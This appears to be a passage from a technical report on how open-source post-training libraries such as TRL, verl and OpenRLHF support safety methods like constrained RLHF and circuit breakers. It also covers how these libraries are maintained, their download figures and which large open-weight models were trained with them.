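The methods that libraries have carried into safety work are general-purpose. TRL's stable tier includes supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO and GRPO, and a team can use them for safety by supplying safety data. The content-moderation study did this with reinforcement learning.

None of the 65 methods in Pan's catalogue was designed specifically for safety. The catalogue covers only reinforcement learning options, so the libraries could still have a safety trainer elsewhere, but there is none in Hugging Face's comparison either, which includes preference methods. Safe RLHF, a well-known form of constrained training, and circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model's internal activations, were released as separate repositories.

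Constrained training maximises a helpfulness reward *r* while keeping the average harm *c* below a limit *d*. In practice, it maximises *r* − λ*c* and updates λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*c* − *d*))

Here *c* is the average harm in the latest batch and η sets how fast λ changes. The penalty grows while the model is too harmful.

TRL lets users combine several rewards with fixed weights, which is the same formula with a constant λ. If λ is 1 and a harmful answer gains 1.5 points for helpfulness but loses 1 point for harm, training still favours it. Enforcing a real constraint would mean raising λ until such answers no longer increased the total reward. TRL gives each reward function access to the state of the training run, so an engineer could probably add this update to λ, but would have to write and test it.

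Representation-based defences are harder to add to a library because their loss depends on activations inside the model, whereas the standard trainers work with the probabilities of output tokens. The penalty on middle-layer activations that reduced false refusals in a small Llama model has the same problem. By Pan's figures, methods that need a new stage or an extra model made up 53% of the excluded papers and 26% of the included ones. A safety method is probably easier to get into a library if it can be expressed as an extra reward or a change to one coefficient.

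### Keeping a library working

TRL's first commit is more than six years old, but version 1.0 came out only on 31 March 2026. Its maintainers now promise to warn users before making breaking changes to the stable trainers, but not to the experimental ones. A method moves to the stable tier if enough people use it to justify maintaining it.

The promise matters because two popular fine-tuning tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, are built on TRL's trainers, so renaming one argument in TRL could break both. According to *AlignTune* (2026), people who use TRL and Unsloth together have to manage environment variables and import order by hand to stop one from interfering with the other.

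Libraries can also remove trainers. Pan found that TRL had removed three experimental ones, for GFPO, DPPO and PAPO. TRL may have removed PPO as well. Hugging Face listed it among TRL's methods in March 2026, but Pan's October catalogue lists it in the other six libraries and not in TRL. A team in the middle of a project should therefore pin its library version and rerun its regression tests before upgrading.

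Companies pay their own staff to do much of this work. Hugging Face does this for TRL, ByteDance for verl and Nvidia for NeMo RL. This gives a library stable support, but only for as long as it suits the company. torchtune, from the PyTorch project, had gone 11 months without a release by March 2026. OpenRLHF has no company behind it, and previous contributors submitted four of the five recent additions that Pan could trace. Such a project could slow down quickly if a few people left.

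Maintainers also have to decide how much checking a new method needs. The general machine-learning library scikit-learn normally waits until an algorithm is three years old and has 200 citations. Post-training libraries can't wait that long and remain useful, but a method added within a month of publication has had little independent testing.

### Downloads and documented use

In March 2026, TRL had 3 million downloads a month, verl about 102,000 and OpenRLHF 3,600. These figures don't show how many people train models with each library. An automated test system that reinstalls TRL 100 times a day produces about 3,000 downloads a month, so 1,000 such systems could account for all 3 million. torchtune still had 371,000 downloads a month despite a lack of new releases. Download counts can also understate use, since a company may install a library from source or keep an internal copy.

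Hugging Face says that TRL "now powers production systems", but adds that most deployments are private. Technical reports are better evidence because developers name the software they used. Pan read reports on 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. In four, the developers named one of the seven libraries: slime for GLM-4.5, AReaL for Ring-1T and for the later Ling and Ring 2.6, and NeMo RL for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia used NeMo RL's predecessor for another model. Developers used in-house systems for seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and didn't name the software for the remaining one.

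Open libraries can therefore handle very large training runs, but most of these developers still relied on their own code. Use of open libraries is probably less common for the strongest closed models, whose developers have the staff to maintain private systems and publish little about them. None of the 13 reports named TRL, even though it leads in downloads.

Developers of private systems can adopt a method without using a library's code. Meituan trained its LongCat-Flash-Thinking model in-house and reported using three methods, including Dr. GRPO, that are found in most of the libraries. Pan couldn't tell whether the libraries had influenced developers like Meituan or whether those developers and the library maintainers had simply read the same papers.
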